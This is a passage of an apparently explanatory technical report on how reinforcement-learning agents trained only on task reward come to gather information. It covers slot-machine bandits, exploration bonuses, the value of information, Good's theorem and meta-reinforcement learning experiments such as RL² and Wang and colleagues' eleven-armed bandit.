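# Exploration and information gathering in agents rewarded only for their task

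## What does it mean for exploration to emerge?

Emergent exploration is information-seeking behaviour that an artificial agent learns in training even though its reward includes no bonus for gathering information. Such an agent will try an unfamiliar option, or run a search that brings no reward by itself, and then do better because of what it found out. This behaviour is studied in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Designers have usually added exploration by hand, so it is of practical interest when agents learn to explore without that help. Emergent exploration is also relevant to a claim from AI safety that agents with very different goals will tend to seek some of the same things, including information, because those things help with almost any goal.

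### Rewards and slot machines

In this field, an agent is a program that observes its surroundings and acts on them step by step. It may play a video game, steer a robot or answer questions using a search engine. Its policy is the rule, which may be partly random, for choosing its next action based on what it has observed. After each action, the agent receives a number called the reward, which the designer has tied to success at some task. Task reward is the reward for doing the task itself, with nothing added for novelty, surprise or learning.

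Training changes the policy so as to raise the return, which is the sum of the rewards still to come, with later ones usually counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ (gamma), a number from 0 to 1, sets how quickly later rewards lose weight. In an example from the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it is 15 steps ahead and 0.84 if it is 17 steps ahead. With γ = 0, the agent is myopic, and only the next reward counts. Developers of language models nearly always set γ = 1, according to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026). A model's answer has a definite end, and often the only reward comes at that point, for being correct.

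The discount factor matters because the rewards from gathering information come later. An agent that gives no weight to later rewards seems to have no reason to use a step to gather information.

The multi-armed bandit is the simplest setting in which gathering information competes with earning reward. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", a nickname for a slot machine. A player faces a row of slot machines with different payout rates and doesn't know any of the rates. Each pull may pay out, and it also gives the player evidence about that machine. Exploitation means playing the machine with the best record so far, and exploration means playing another machine to learn about it.

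A player who only exploits can get stuck. Suppose one machine pays on six pulls in ten, another pays on four in ten, and the player tries each once. About one time in six, the better machine will lose and the worse one will win. The worse machine's average can then never fall to zero, while the better machine's average stays at zero, so a "greedy" player, who always picks the machine with the best average, never goes back to the better one. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, gives the everyday example of a shopper who once found a way to the supermarket and has taken the same route ever since.

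### Adding exploration by hand

The usual remedies are either undirected methods, which pick exploratory actions at random, or directed methods, which use some record of what the agent has seen. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2021) traces this division to a 1992 classification by Sebastian Thrun.

The best-known undirected method is ε-greedy (epsilon-greedy). With ε = 0.1, the agent takes the best-looking action nine times in ten and otherwise acts at random. This will eventually rescue the stuck gambler, but it ignores how much better one action looks than another. With two actions, the worse-looking one gets a 5% chance whether the agent's reward estimates are 1 and 9 or 4.9 and 5.1. Boltzmann exploration makes the probabilities vary smoothly with the estimates. In a comparison in *Reinforcement Learning*, it almost never picks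 the worse-looking action when the estimates are 1 and 9, but picks it 45% of the time when they are 4.9 and 5.1. However, it depends only on the estimates, so an action the agent has tried once gets the same chance as one it has tried ten thousand times if their estimates are equal.

Both rules are undirected noise, meaning randomness in the choice of actions that isn't aimed at any particular information. Neither changes the reward. Entropy regularisation, a common variant, is closer to rewarding exploration because it adds a term to what training maximises. But that term favours less predictable choices equally whether or not there is anything to discover.

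An exploration bonus, by contrast, changes the reward. In place of r, the agent trains on

r + βb

where b measures how new or surprising the latest experience was and β sets how much that counts. Researchers also call b an intrinsic reward. In Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, the bonus depends on N, an estimate of how often the agent has already met a similar screen in an Atari game, and the whole added term is 0.05 × (N + 0.01)^(−1/2). A wholly new screen therefore earns 0.5, a screen met once before about 0.05, and a screen met a hundred times 0.005. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, used prediction error instead: the agent tries to predict the consequences of its own actions, and b is large where it predicts badly.

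In a famous early success, Bellemare and colleagues used one of these bonuses to train an agent that learned to get through 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level of *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game with very rare rewards where most earlier agents scored close to zero. But *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2019) compared several bonuses using the same learning algorithm and the same amount of play, and found that plain ε-greedy did about as well on five of six hard games. On easier games, the bonuses typically lowered scores.

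One problem with rewarding novelty or surprise is that they are only proxies for information. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) added a television with unpredictable pictures to a maze, and agents with a prediction-error bonus learned drastically more slowly. Because the pictures are random, they stay surprising and the bonus never runs out.

Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, formalise this worry as a theorem. Their example is a machine with an alarm that will ring once, after an unknown delay, or never. At startup the agent makes a permanent choice between "inspection" and "play". Inspection reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, then leaves a display switched off. Play keeps the display running, showing digits and colours that follow a random rule the agent already knows, but the agent loses the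 chance to learn at startup whether the alarm will ring. Inspection is more informative, since an agent that inspects could simulate the display's output itself. Yet over any run of 64 steps or more, every policy that maximises a Bellemare-type count bonus skips inspection, because the display offers more variety.

Designers still use bonuses, sometimes with good reason. In *Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning*, Kong, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write mathematical proofs with access to a textbook. A correct proof earned an extra β if the model had successfully consulted the book at least once, with β falling from 1 to 0.25 during training. They added the bonus because rewarding correctness alone could raise accuracy while the model's use of the book declined. Some of the lost look-ups would probably have been useful, even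 if the model no longer needed others, because it did better across domains when the team combined the bonus with finer-grained credit for useful look-ups. Task reward therefore does not reliably teach a model to look things up, even when doing so would help.

### What counts as emergent

In this report, exploration is emergent when a trained agent takes actions that are useful because of the information they reveal, even though its training reward contains no term for novelty, surprise, uncertainty or learning.

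The blog post *Emergent Exploration* makes the second condition precise with a small example that has two states, A and B. Acting in A always earns 0. Acting in B earns either +1 at every step or −1 at every step, with equal odds, and the agent, which starts in A, does not know which. The first step in B earns 0 on average, the same as staying in A. But an agent that visits B can stay if it turns out to be good and go back if it turns out to be bad. Over L steps, that plan earns 0.5(L − 1) on average, against 0 for never leaving A. The whole benefit of the first move comes from being able to choose afterwards with better knowledge, which decision theorists call the value of information. The post uses the example to describe AIXI, an idealised learner that works out the best plan from its beliefs. Experiments are needed to find out whether training gives a real network the same behaviour.

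The condition on reward is easy to see in a pair of search agents from *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026). One earned 1 if its final answer matched the correct one exactly and 0 if it did not. The other could earn an additional 0.1 for retrieving a set of documents that no other attempt in the same training batch had retrieved. Only the plain agent's searching could count as emergent. (It also gained more new capability than the agent with the bonus, though a hardware conflict cut the bonus run short, so the comparison is a weak one.)

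The condition on behaviour rules out the ε-greedy gambler. Its random pulls provide information, but it does not make them because of what it might learn.

Some researchers use "emergent exploration" differently. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) studies agents that learn several skills for moving objects before they receive any reward. It attributes this to an implicit reward in the learning algorithm, which draws the agent towards states that look like its goal. These agents have no added exploration bonus either, but they explore because of the algorithm's own objective, whereas the agents in this report explore because doing so has raised their task reward.

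Training without an exploration bonus can also still involve a lot of engineering that encourages exploration. In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, Rentschler and Roberts (2025) trained a language model on slot machines and small grid mazes with task reward alone. They used meta-reinforcement learning, in which one agent with memory trains on many related tasks. They generated all the training data from uniformly random actions, and kept each set of machines or each maze in place for a run of attempts, 30 on average in the main experiments, so that an early discovery would stay useful. They also gave the model a long memory and filled it with random play before each test. These choices don't reward the agent for gathering information, but they make information useful and give the agent experience from which it can learn this.

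Designers can make other choices of the same sort, such as using a curriculum, which puts easier tasks before harder ones, or including tasks that no agent can solve without first gathering information. Noise in training may be hard to do without, because an agent that never finds good behaviour by chance may never learn to explore on purpose. *Emergent Exploration* points out that hand-designed exploration is part of the optimisation, whereas emergent exploration is part of the policy that the optimisation produces. So noise in training does not rule out emergent exploration, which should be judged by what the trained agent does.

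The definition does not settle every case cleanly. In *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026), one language model, the explorer, trains with a novelty bonus. A second model, the student, learns from a filtered selection of the explorer's reasoning and then trains on correctness alone. The student never receives a bonus, so any exploring it does could be emergent under the definition. But it began from examples that a bonus helped to produce, so it seems better not to count it as good evidence of emergence. Pretrained language models raise a milder form of the same doubt, since they start from text by people who often look things up.

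### Behaviour, means and end

Rentschler and Roberts introduce their subject with the example of children playing repeated rounds of hide-and-seek. The seeker remembers where her friends hid in earlier rounds. Now and then she checks a less familiar place, because what she learns there may help her tag more hiders later.

We can make three claims about this child, which people often confuse when they discuss AI agents. The weakest is that she gathers information. Anyone watching could confirm this, and it would also be true of a child who wandered at random and happened to open a new cupboard.

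The claim that she gathers information in order to win is stronger. Testing it requires changing how useful the information is. If she learns that this is the last round, she should stop checking odd corners and go straight to the likeliest spots. If different children with different habits will be hiding next time, today's discoveries are less useful to her, and she should put less effort into making them. A random wanderer would carry on as before in both cases.

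Or she may want to find things out for its own sake. She might then keep opening cupboards after the others have gone home, or let an easy tag go because a locked shed looks interesting. Philosophers would call her interest terminal, as opposed to the instrumental interest of a child who only wants to win. The two children can behave identically as long as looking around helps to win the game.

Rentschler and Roberts define exploration as choosing actions "with the aim of acquiring information", but their main measure is the total reward an agent collects. A high total is good evidence that the agent obtained useful information and used it. It is weaker evidence that the agent chose its actions in order to get that information, particularly in an experiment where random play had filled the agent's memory before it made its first choice.

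The word "intrinsic" adds to the confusion. Reinforcement learning borrowed it from psychology, as Amin and colleagues describe. Psychologists call motivation intrinsic when an activity is satisfying in itself and extrinsic when a person does it for some separate outcome. In an agent, an intrinsic reward is the number b that a designer or an algorithm adds to r. An agent trained with such a bonus has been rewarded for novelty, but it may or may not now want novelty for its own sake. The same is true of an agent trained without a bonus, just as a child who only ever got points for tags could still grow fond of looking in cupboards.

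## Why would an agent paid only for its task spend effort on finding things out?

Checking an unfamiliar corner can benefit the hide-and-seek player even if she has no curiosity. Whether it does depends on how much she loses by taking the detour and how much her later choices improve, and decision theorists have a way to compare the two.

### Information and a single choice

In 1931 the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson wrote about a photographer deciding whether to travel to a country town on Sunday. He can take his pictures there only if the weather is fine. In *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Torsell (2024) presents Hosiasson's paper as a neglected early account of why we prefer to act on more evidence rather than less.

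Suppose the trip earns 60 in fine weather and loses 40 in rain, staying at home earns nothing, and fine weather and rain are equally likely. Going is then worth ½ × 60 − ½ × 40 = 10 on average, so he should go. If he could first see a perfect forecast, he would go on fine days and stay at home on wet ones, for an average of ½ × 60 + ½ × 0 = 30. The forecast is therefore worth 30 − 10 = 20 to him, and he should be willing to pay up to that much for it.

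The value of information is this expected gain from choosing after learning something instead of before:

VOI = E_o[max_a E(U | a, o)] − max_a E(U | a)

Here U is utility, a number measuring how good the outcome is, a is the act, o is the observation, and E is an average weighted by the agent's beliefs. To calculate the first term, we find the value of the best act for each possible observation, then average those values, weighted by how likely each observation is. The second term is the value of the best act on present beliefs. The engineer Ronald Howard put prices on information this way in 1966, using the case of a company bidding against rivals for a construction contract.

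A less reliable forecast is worth less, and it can be worth nothing even if it is informative. If the photographer's forecast is right 80% of the time, it is worth 10. If it is right 55% of the time, a forecast of rain lowers the chance of fine weather from 50% to 45%. The trip still earns 5 on average at 45%, so he would go anyway, and the forecast is worth nothing to him. The trip breaks even when the chance of fine weather is 40%, so a forecast must be more than 60% accurate to change his decision.

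### Free information and Good's theorem

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never has negative expected value for a rational agent. He was responding to the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why someone betting on a horse should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less, if both correctly reflect their evidence.

The proof is short. Let f(j, k) be the expected utility of act j if the observation turns out to be k, multiplied by the probability of k. An agent who chooses without looking must pick one act to cover every possible observation, and gets

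max_j Σ_k f(j, k).

An agent who looks first can pick a different act for each observation, and gets

Σ_k max_j f(j, k).

Leaving aside the effort of looking, an agent that looks before it acts can expect at least as much reward as one that doesn't, because it can still choose the same act every time. It can expect more unless a single act is best whatever it sees.

Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, shows the same thing with a graph. If p is the chance of fine weather, the photographer's trip is worth 100p − 40 and staying at home is worth 0. The value of his best act is therefore 0 up to p = 0.4 and rises in a straight line after that. A forecast will move p up or down, but before he hears it, the average of the values p might move to equals its current value. Because the graph bends upwards, spreading p out never lowers the average value of his best act, and raises it only if p might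 land on both sides of the bend. Skyrms uses this reasoning to extend the theorem to evidence that makes something more likely without settling it. This matters for artificial agents because much of what they observe is noisy.

Besides free information, the theorem assumes that looking does not change the situation. Skyrms gives a counterexample from a film comedy in which Costello, told to keep a match dry, lights it to check that it is dry. The theorem also assumes that the agent expects to revise its beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence, and then to take the best act. Skyrms's "compulsive loser" updates correctly but then chooses the worst act available, so it should avoid information.

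Schwarz argues in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* that even these assumptions don't quite suffice. For example, a reader who would enjoy a crime novel more than a biography is worse off if they learn who the villain is before reading it, even though the book hasn't changed. In some of Schwarz's other cases, a predictor fills boxes with money depending on whether she expects the agent to look for information.

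The theorem also depends on the agent's decision theory. Skyrms shows that it fails under evidential decision theory, which judges an act by what it would be evidence for. In his example, an agent can take a closed box alone or take both the box and a visible $1,000. A predictor has put a million dollars in the box only if she expects the agent to take it alone. An agent following evidential decision theory would turn down a free look inside. It knows that after looking it would take both, whatever it saw, and that would be evidence that the box is empty.

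Slot machines and mazes rarely involve predictors or stories that information could spoil. For a reinforcement-learning agent, the assumption that usually fails is that information is free, because looking takes a step that could have earned reward. We therefore need to compare the value of information with the reward given up to get it, over a whole run of choices.

### Beliefs as part of the state

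The standard approach is to count the agent's beliefs as part of its state. *Knowledge is reward* (2021) gives the example of a Caribbean island with buried treasure. Two people on the island are in different states if only one of them knows about the treasure, and being there is worth more to the one who knows.

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, point out that when slot machines pay either 1 or nothing, independently of one another, an agent needs only the number of wins and losses on each machine to represent its belief. If the agent starts out thinking every payout rate equally likely, a machine with w wins and l losses has a probability of (w + 1)/(w + l + 2) of paying next time. That is 1/2 for an untried machine, 2/3 after one win and 1/3 after one loss.

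Suppose the agent can choose between an untried machine like this and a familiar one that pays exactly 0.55 on every pull. With one pull left, it should take the 0.55. With two pulls left, the familiar machine would earn 1.10. Starting with the untried machine earns 0.5 on average, and the agent can then stay after a win or switch after a loss:

0.5 + ½ × 0.667 + ½ × 0.55 = 1.108

Trying the untried machine first loses 0.05 on average on the first pull, but it raises the average value of the second pull from 0.55 to 0.608, which is slightly more than the loss. With three pulls left, starting with the untried machine earns 1.725 on average, against 1.658 for starting with the familiar one and then playing optimally.

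The same calculation works for any task. Let s be the agent's physical state and b its beliefs. The value of being in that position is

V(s, b) = max_a [ R(s, b, a) + γ Σ_o P(o | s, b, a) V(s′, b′) ]

where R is the task reward the agent expects from action a, and o is what it might observe as a result, including the reward. The new state is s′, and b′ is what the agent will believe after updating on o. This is a Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, which defines the value of a position in terms of the positions that can follow it. A policy that always takes the maximising action is Bayes-optimal, meaning that it has the highest expected reward given the agent's prior, its initial beliefs about which task it might be facing.

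The equation contains no exploration bonus. *Reinforcement Learning* notes that adding beliefs to the state leaves the rewards unchanged. V(s′, b′) already includes the value of what an action reveals, since a better-informed agent will make better choices and so earn more task reward. Adding a bonus would count the information twice. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, say that the optimal agent must "plan through its own learning", meaning that it considers what it will know later when deciding what to do now.

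In the slot-machine example, the familiar machine would have to pay a sure 0.556 per pull to be as attractive as the untried one with two pulls left, and 0.591 with three, although the untried machine's expected payout is only 0.5. When play never ends and later rewards are discounted, this break-even payment is called the machine's Gittins index, after the statistician John Gittins. The agent can work out each machine's index from that machine's record alone, and the best policy is always to pull the machine with the highest index. Mikulik and colleagues used these indices to compute the ideal play on two-armed bandits.

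The method does not work if pulling one machine gives information about another, and few other cases have a neat solution. With n machines and h pulls, the number of possible beliefs grows roughly as h to the power 2n, according to *Reinforcement Learning*. So for ten machines, doubling the number of pulls multiplies the work by about a million, and a world with rooms and objects requires far more work.

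This difficulty helps explain why designers add bonuses. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a method by Kolter and Ng that solves the equation with the agent's beliefs held fixed. This makes the problem manageable but removes the benefit of learning, so they add a bonus for each action to make up for it. The bonus shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of times the agent has tried the action. Lidayan and colleagues likewise say that novelty bonuses are popular because common learning algorithms do not account for the value of information by themselves.

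### Buying information from an eleventh arm

In most simple bandits, the agent gets information as a by-product of trying to win. In *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) designed a bandit in which the most informative arm, or machine, is a poor choice for its payment alone. Nine of the eleven arms pay 1, and a hidden target pays 5. The last arm is never the target, but it pays a tenth of the target's number, so a payment of 0.2 means that the target is arm 2. Its payment ranges from 0.1 to 1 and averages 0.55. The agent knows which arm is informative. Each episode lasts five pulls, with the target placed at random.

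With one pull left, the agent should guess among the ten ordinary arms. A guess earns (5 + 9 × 1)/10 = 1.4 on average, which is 0.85 more immediate reward than the 0.55 from pulling the informative arm.

Over five pulls, with no discounting, an agent that guesses once and sticks with the same arm earns 5 × 1.4 = 7.0. It does better to search arm by arm until it finds the target. Its chance of having found the target by pull t is t/10, so its expected reward on that pull is 1 + 4t/10, and the total is

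1.4 + 1.8 + 2.2 + 2.6 + 3.0 = 11.0

But an agent that asks first will know where the target is for all four remaining pulls, and earns

0.55 + 4 × 5 = 20.55

An agent can search without looking ahead. After a wrong guess, trying that arm again would yield a reward of 1, while the untried ordinary arms average 1.44, so even a greedy agent with correct beliefs would try another arm. Only asking requires the agent to give up a higher expected immediate reward. The network that Wang and colleagues trained on task reward still learned to ask first.

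To see how much depends on the prize, let the target pay T instead of 5. Asking first now earns 0.55 + 4T. Searching earns 5 + 1.5(T − 1), which is 3.5 + 1.5T. Asking is better when

0.55 + 4T > 3.5 + 1.5T

or T > 1.18. If T = 1, all ten ordinary arms are the same. The informative arm still reveals which one is the "target", but the agent can do nothing with this and loses 0.45 by asking.

The threshold also depends on how many pulls remain:

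| Pulls left | Ask first (target pays 5) | Search arm by arm (target pays 5) | Asking is better if the target pays more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 1.40 | never better |
| 2 | 5.55 | 3.20 | 1.64 |
| 3 | 10.55 | 5.40 | 1.32 |
| 4 | 15.55 | 8.00 | 1.23 |
| 5 | 20.55 | 11.00 | 1.18 |

An agent that cares only about its task should therefore gather information only when the answer could change a choice that matters and there is enough time left to use it. Discounting future rewards has a similar effect to having less time. Wang and colleagues trained their network with γ = 0.8, at which asking is worth 12.36 and searching 6.81. Over five pulls, searching would be the better plan only if the discount factor were below about 0.22.

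Uncertainty alone does not make an agent seek information. In Thompson sampling, a popular shortcut, the agent draws a random guess about the world according to its beliefs, then acts as if the guess were true. On this bandit, it might guess that the target is arm 7 and pull arm 7. It will never pull the informative arm, because no guess about the target makes that arm the best one. Wang and colleagues gave the method the correct prior and found that it searched through the possible targets, earning 11.0 on average.

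The value of an answer also depends on whether the agent could get it later. Lidayan and colleagues define the value of what an agent has learned as what it can expect to earn now minus what it could expect to earn from the same physical state with only its initial beliefs. With four pulls left, an agent that knows the target will earn 20, while one that doesn't could still ask and earn 15.55. By this definition the answer is worth 4.45, even though it is worth 12 to an agent that would otherwise have to search.

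This way of valuing information also avoids the problem of the television with random pictures. Lidayan and colleagues note that watching it may give an agent more information, but that this information has no value if it cannot help the agent earn more reward. Exploring an empty part of a maze does have value, because the agent can then concentrate its search on the rest. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) makes the general point that optimal exploration reduces only the uncertainty that limits future reward.

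An ideal agent may never find out some things that would have been useful to know. Lidayan and colleagues imagine a caterpillar that hatches on a weed it can eat. One time in ten, a nearby bush has better food, but crawling there takes energy. If the caterpillar gives enough weight to future meals, it should go and look, since it can always come back. If it discounts them steeply, it should stay, even though the bush might have fed it better for the rest of its life. A bad enough prior can also leave an agent stuck, as *Emergent Exploration* points out about AIXI. For example, a caterpillar that hatched certain that the bush was bare would have no reason to check it, however long it had to live.

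## How does training on many tasks teach an agent to explore?

The Bellman equation over beliefs is too large to solve for most tasks, so meta-reinforcement learning instead trains a network with memory on a long series of related tasks, using only task reward. If each task has something useful hidden in it, policies that find it early tend to earn more reward, and training makes those policies more likely.

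Two groups developed this method in parallel. In *RL²* (short for "fast reinforcement learning via slow reinforcement learning"), Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) tested it mostly on problems with little structure, such as slot machines with unrelated payout rates. Wang and colleagues, who designed the bandit with one informative arm, focused on tasks with regularities that an agent could learn to use.

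### Inside a task block

Training repeats five steps:

1. Draw a task at random, such as a new set of slot machines or a new maze, and clear the network's memory.
2. Let the network act. At each step, its input includes what it observes, its last action and the reward for that action.
3. When an episode ends, return the agent to the start of the same task, but leave its memory as it is.
4. At the end of the task block, adjust the network's weights to raise the reward summed over the whole block. (In practice, each adjustment uses a batch of many blocks.)
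5. Draw a new task and begin again.

Both groups used recurrent networks, which combine each new input with a set of numbers carried over from the previous step. These numbers are the network's memory. The weights don't change during a block, so the memory has to hold everything the agent learns about the current task. In Wang and colleagues' bandit experiments, the memory had only 48 units.

The outer loop slowly adjusts the weights, and the inner loop quickly changes the memory. After training, researchers freeze the weights and give the agent new tasks. Any improvement on those tasks comes from the inner loop alone.

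Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, write the quantity that the outer loop maximises as

J(θ) = E_task[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γ^(HT) r_HT ]

where θ stands for the weights, H is the number of episodes in a task block and T is the number of steps in an episode. E_task is an average over the tasks that training might draw. Ordinary reinforcement learning would stop the sum at T, the end of a single episode.

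The longer sum lets training favor gathering information early. Roughly speaking, the outer loop makes an action more likely if more reward than expected follows it. Since the sum continues past the end of the episode, an action in the first episode also gets credit for reward in later ones. Beck and colleagues give the example of a robot cook in an unfamiliar kitchen. Opening every cupboard delays the first meal, but the robot can cook later meals faster because it knows where the pots are. If the reward from those meals counts, training will strengthen the habit of opening cupboards in new kitchens.

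Designers can also leave rewards from the first few episodes out of the sum that the agent is trained to maximize. Beck and colleagues note that this encourages bolder exploration, because mistakes in those episodes don't reduce the sum. RL² counts rewards from the first step, so any reward its agents lose by exploring lowers their total.

Without a free period, the objective is the one that a Bayes-optimal policy maximises, and the distribution of training tasks acts as the prior. The designers don't have to write down this prior or calculate with it, because the network trains on tasks sampled from it. In *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) argue on theoretical grounds that a network trained this way will act almost as if it were updating beliefs by Bayes' rule. Mikulik and colleagues tested this on bandits and prediction problems, and found that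 the trained networks did behave much like Bayes-optimal agents. They also showed that Bayes-optimal agents are fixed points of the training process, so a network that becomes Bayes-optimal will stay that way, although this doesn't guarantee that training will make it Bayes-optimal in the first place.

### How well RL² explores

Duan and colleagues trained networks on slot machines that paid 1 or nothing on each pull, with payout rates equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. They then compared the networks with standard methods on 1,000 new sets of machines. The table gives the average total reward in four of their nine settings.

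| Setting | Greedy | Thompson sampling | Gittins index (approximate) | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 pulls, 5 arms | 6.6 | 5.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 100 pulls, 5 arms | 74.8 | 74.7 | 78.3 | 78.7 |
| 100 pulls, 50 arms | 78.0 | 64.5 | 85.2 | 84.9 |
| 500 pulls, 50 arms | 402.8 | 427.2 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

RL² can slightly outscore the Gittins index because the index is optimal only when play never ends, and Duan and colleagues had to approximate it.

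The ten-pull result is weak evidence of exploration, since a greedy player does almost as well. The settings with 50 arms are more informative. In those, RL² closes nearly all of the gap between greedy play and the Gittins index over 100 pulls, and about three fifths of it over 500 pulls.

The network could represent a better strategy than the one it learned from reward. When Duan and colleagues trained the same kind of network to copy the choices of the Gittins method, it scored as well as that method. The discount factor may also have contributed to this shortfall. Training used γ = 0.99, so a reward 100 pulls ahead counted for only 0.37 times as much as an immediate one, and the agent had less reason to explore than a player who cared equally about all 500 pulls.

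The second test used small random worlds with ten states and five actions, in which an action affects both the reward and where the agent goes next. Each episode lasted ten steps. With ten episodes per block, RL² earned 156.2 on average, and the best standard method, Kolter and Ng's exploration bonus, earned 150.2. With 100 episodes per block, RL² earned 1,913.7, and four standard methods earned more. The best of them, an optimistic variant of Thompson sampling, earned 1,973.9.

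Duan and colleagues think RL² did better than its rivals in the short blocks because it stopped exploring sooner. Ten episodes are too few to learn how one of these worlds works, so an agent that tries to learn this wastes most of its time. An agent that values information only for the reward it brings should therefore stop exploring early. Duan and colleagues inferred this explanation from the scores and did not measure how much each method explored.

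The third test was a maze that the agent saw only through images. The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the target and lost 0.04 for each step, plus a further 0.001 for bumping into a wall. The maze and the target stayed the same for two episodes. In new mazes of the size used in training, the best network took an average of 52.4 steps to reach the target in the first episode and 39.1 in the second. At 0.04 per step, this reduction adds about 0.53 to the total reward, more than half the reward for reaching the target. In mazes larger than any used in training, the average fell from 180.1 steps to 151.8.

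The agent clearly remembered something from the first episode, but not always enough. In 8% of the small mazes and 29% of the large ones, it took longer in the second episode. Duan and colleagues saw it occasionally forget where the target was and start searching again. These figures come from the best training run, and results varied greatly between runs that differed only in their random starting weights.

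In the maze, the agent had to find the target in the first episode anyway, so it would have searched even if there had been no second episode. Its search therefore doesn't show that it would give up reward to get information. Bandits are a better test, because trying a machine that looks worse immediately lowers the agent's expected reward.

### Paying for information

In Wang and colleagues' eleven-armed bandit, an agent must give up immediate reward to get information, because pulling the informative arm earns less than guessing would on average. After training, with its weights frozen, their network pulled the informative arm first and the target arm on the other four pulls, even though the target was in a new random place each episode.

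Thompson sampling never does this, and neither does UCB, the other standard method they tested. UCB, short for "upper confidence bound", scores each arm by its average reward plus a margin for uncertainty, which shrinks as the agent tries that arm more often. It picks the arm with the highest score, so it tries every arm once before repeating any. With eleven arms and five pulls, it runs out of pulls before it can use what it finds, even if it hits the target on the first pull.

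This is the clearest evidence in either paper that task reward alone can teach an agent to give up immediate reward for information. However, the informative arm was in the same position in every block, so the network could have learned a fixed habit of starting with arm 11 and a rule for turning its reward into the next choice. Training in the outer loop would then have favored getting the information because it was worth the lost reward, and the trained agent would not need to work this out itself. A harder test would be to change which arm is informative, or whether it is worth consulting, and see whether the agent adjusts.

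In a simpler experiment, Wang and colleagues used two machines with unrelated payout rates and blocks of 100 pulls. After 20,000 training blocks, their networks did better than Thompson sampling and UCB, though not as well as the Gittins index. (This is an average over the best five of 100 combinations of training settings.) When they removed only the last reward from the network's input, performance fell to chance on this bandit and all their others.

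In that experiment, the outer loop was still using reward to adjust the weights. But in meta-RL, reward is also evidence about the current task. The weights can store only what is true across many blocks, and neither machine is better across all of them, so the agent has to learn which is better in the current block from the rewards its pulls earn.

How the agent learns to use this evidence depends on its training tasks. Wang and colleagues also trained networks on pairs of machines with linked payout rates, so that if one paid with probability p, the other paid with probability 1 − p. On new linked pairs, these networks did about as well as the Gittins index and better than networks trained on unrelated machines, but they did worse on unrelated machines.

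This is probably because a pull on either linked machine is equally informative about both, so an agent trained on linked pairs never needs to try the worse-looking machine to learn about it. With unrelated machines it sometimes needs to, but its training has given it no reason to do so. Meta-RL therefore teaches an agent to look for the kinds of information that were useful in its training tasks, in the ways that worked there, rather than to explore in general.

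### An inner procedure unlike the outer one

A trained agent can learn within a block in a very different way from the algorithm that trained it. In the eleven-armed bandit, the training algorithm explored through undirected noise, which Wang and colleagues gradually phased out, whereas the trained agent explores with a single, well-chosen pull.

The two loops can also differ greatly in speed. Wang and colleagues adapted psychologist Harry Harlow's 1949 experiment on monkeys. In each block, the agent repeatedly chooses between two unfamiliar pictures, one of which always earns 1 while the other always loses 1. The first choice has to be a guess, but from the second choice on, the best agents always picked the right picture, even with pictures that had never appeared in training. It took about 100,000 blocks of training to produce an agent that could learn from a single example. Even with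 the best settings and the better of two network designs, only 43% of training runs produced agents that performed this well.

Trained networks can adjust how fast they learn. In another experiment, the payout rates of two machines changed during each block, quickly in some and slowly in others. When rates change quickly, old results soon stop being useful, so each new result should have more influence. Wang and colleagues fitted a simple learning rule to the network's choices and found that the network gave new results more weight in the fast-changing blocks. Its own rewards were the only input that revealed how fast the rates were changing.

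A third difference is in planning. In what neuroscientists call the two-step task, the agent's first action takes it to place A or place B. Action 1 leads to A 75% of the time and to B otherwise, while action 2 has the opposite odds. One place gives a reward 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time, and the agent doesn't know which is which.

Suppose the agent takes action 1, ends up in B by chance and gets a reward. A simple learner would repeat the rewarded action. A learner that uses its knowledge of the task would switch to action 2, which is more likely to lead back to B. The trained network switched, although the algorithm that trained it only strengthens rewarded actions. Neuroscientists usually take this pattern as a sign of planning with an internal model, but Wang and colleagues point out that a system can produce it without such planning if it represents its situation in the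 right way. They suspect that their network did this.

In some other kinds of meta-RL, the designer chooses the inner procedure. The best-known example is MAML ("model-agnostic meta-learning"). Its outer loop searches for starting weights from which a few steps of ordinary training are enough to learn a new task. These steps need whole episodes of data, so, as Beck and colleagues point out, a robot cook using MAML might touch a hot stove several times before learning not to. An agent that learns through its memory can stop after the first touch.

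Many versions of MAML also omit the term that credits early actions for later reward, because it makes training much noisier. Omitting it weakens the incentive to explore, even though the stated objective still includes the later reward.

### Agents with explicit beliefs

In RL², the network learns what to remember without a separate component for beliefs about the task. *VariBAD* (Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues, 2019) instead represents the agent's beliefs about the current task with a separate recurrent network, called an encoder. The encoder takes the agent's experience so far and produces a probability distribution over a few numbers that summarise the task. A second network, the decoder, uses this summary to predict the states and rewards of the whole block, including those the agent has not reached yet. Training the encoder to reduce these prediction errors improves its beliefs.

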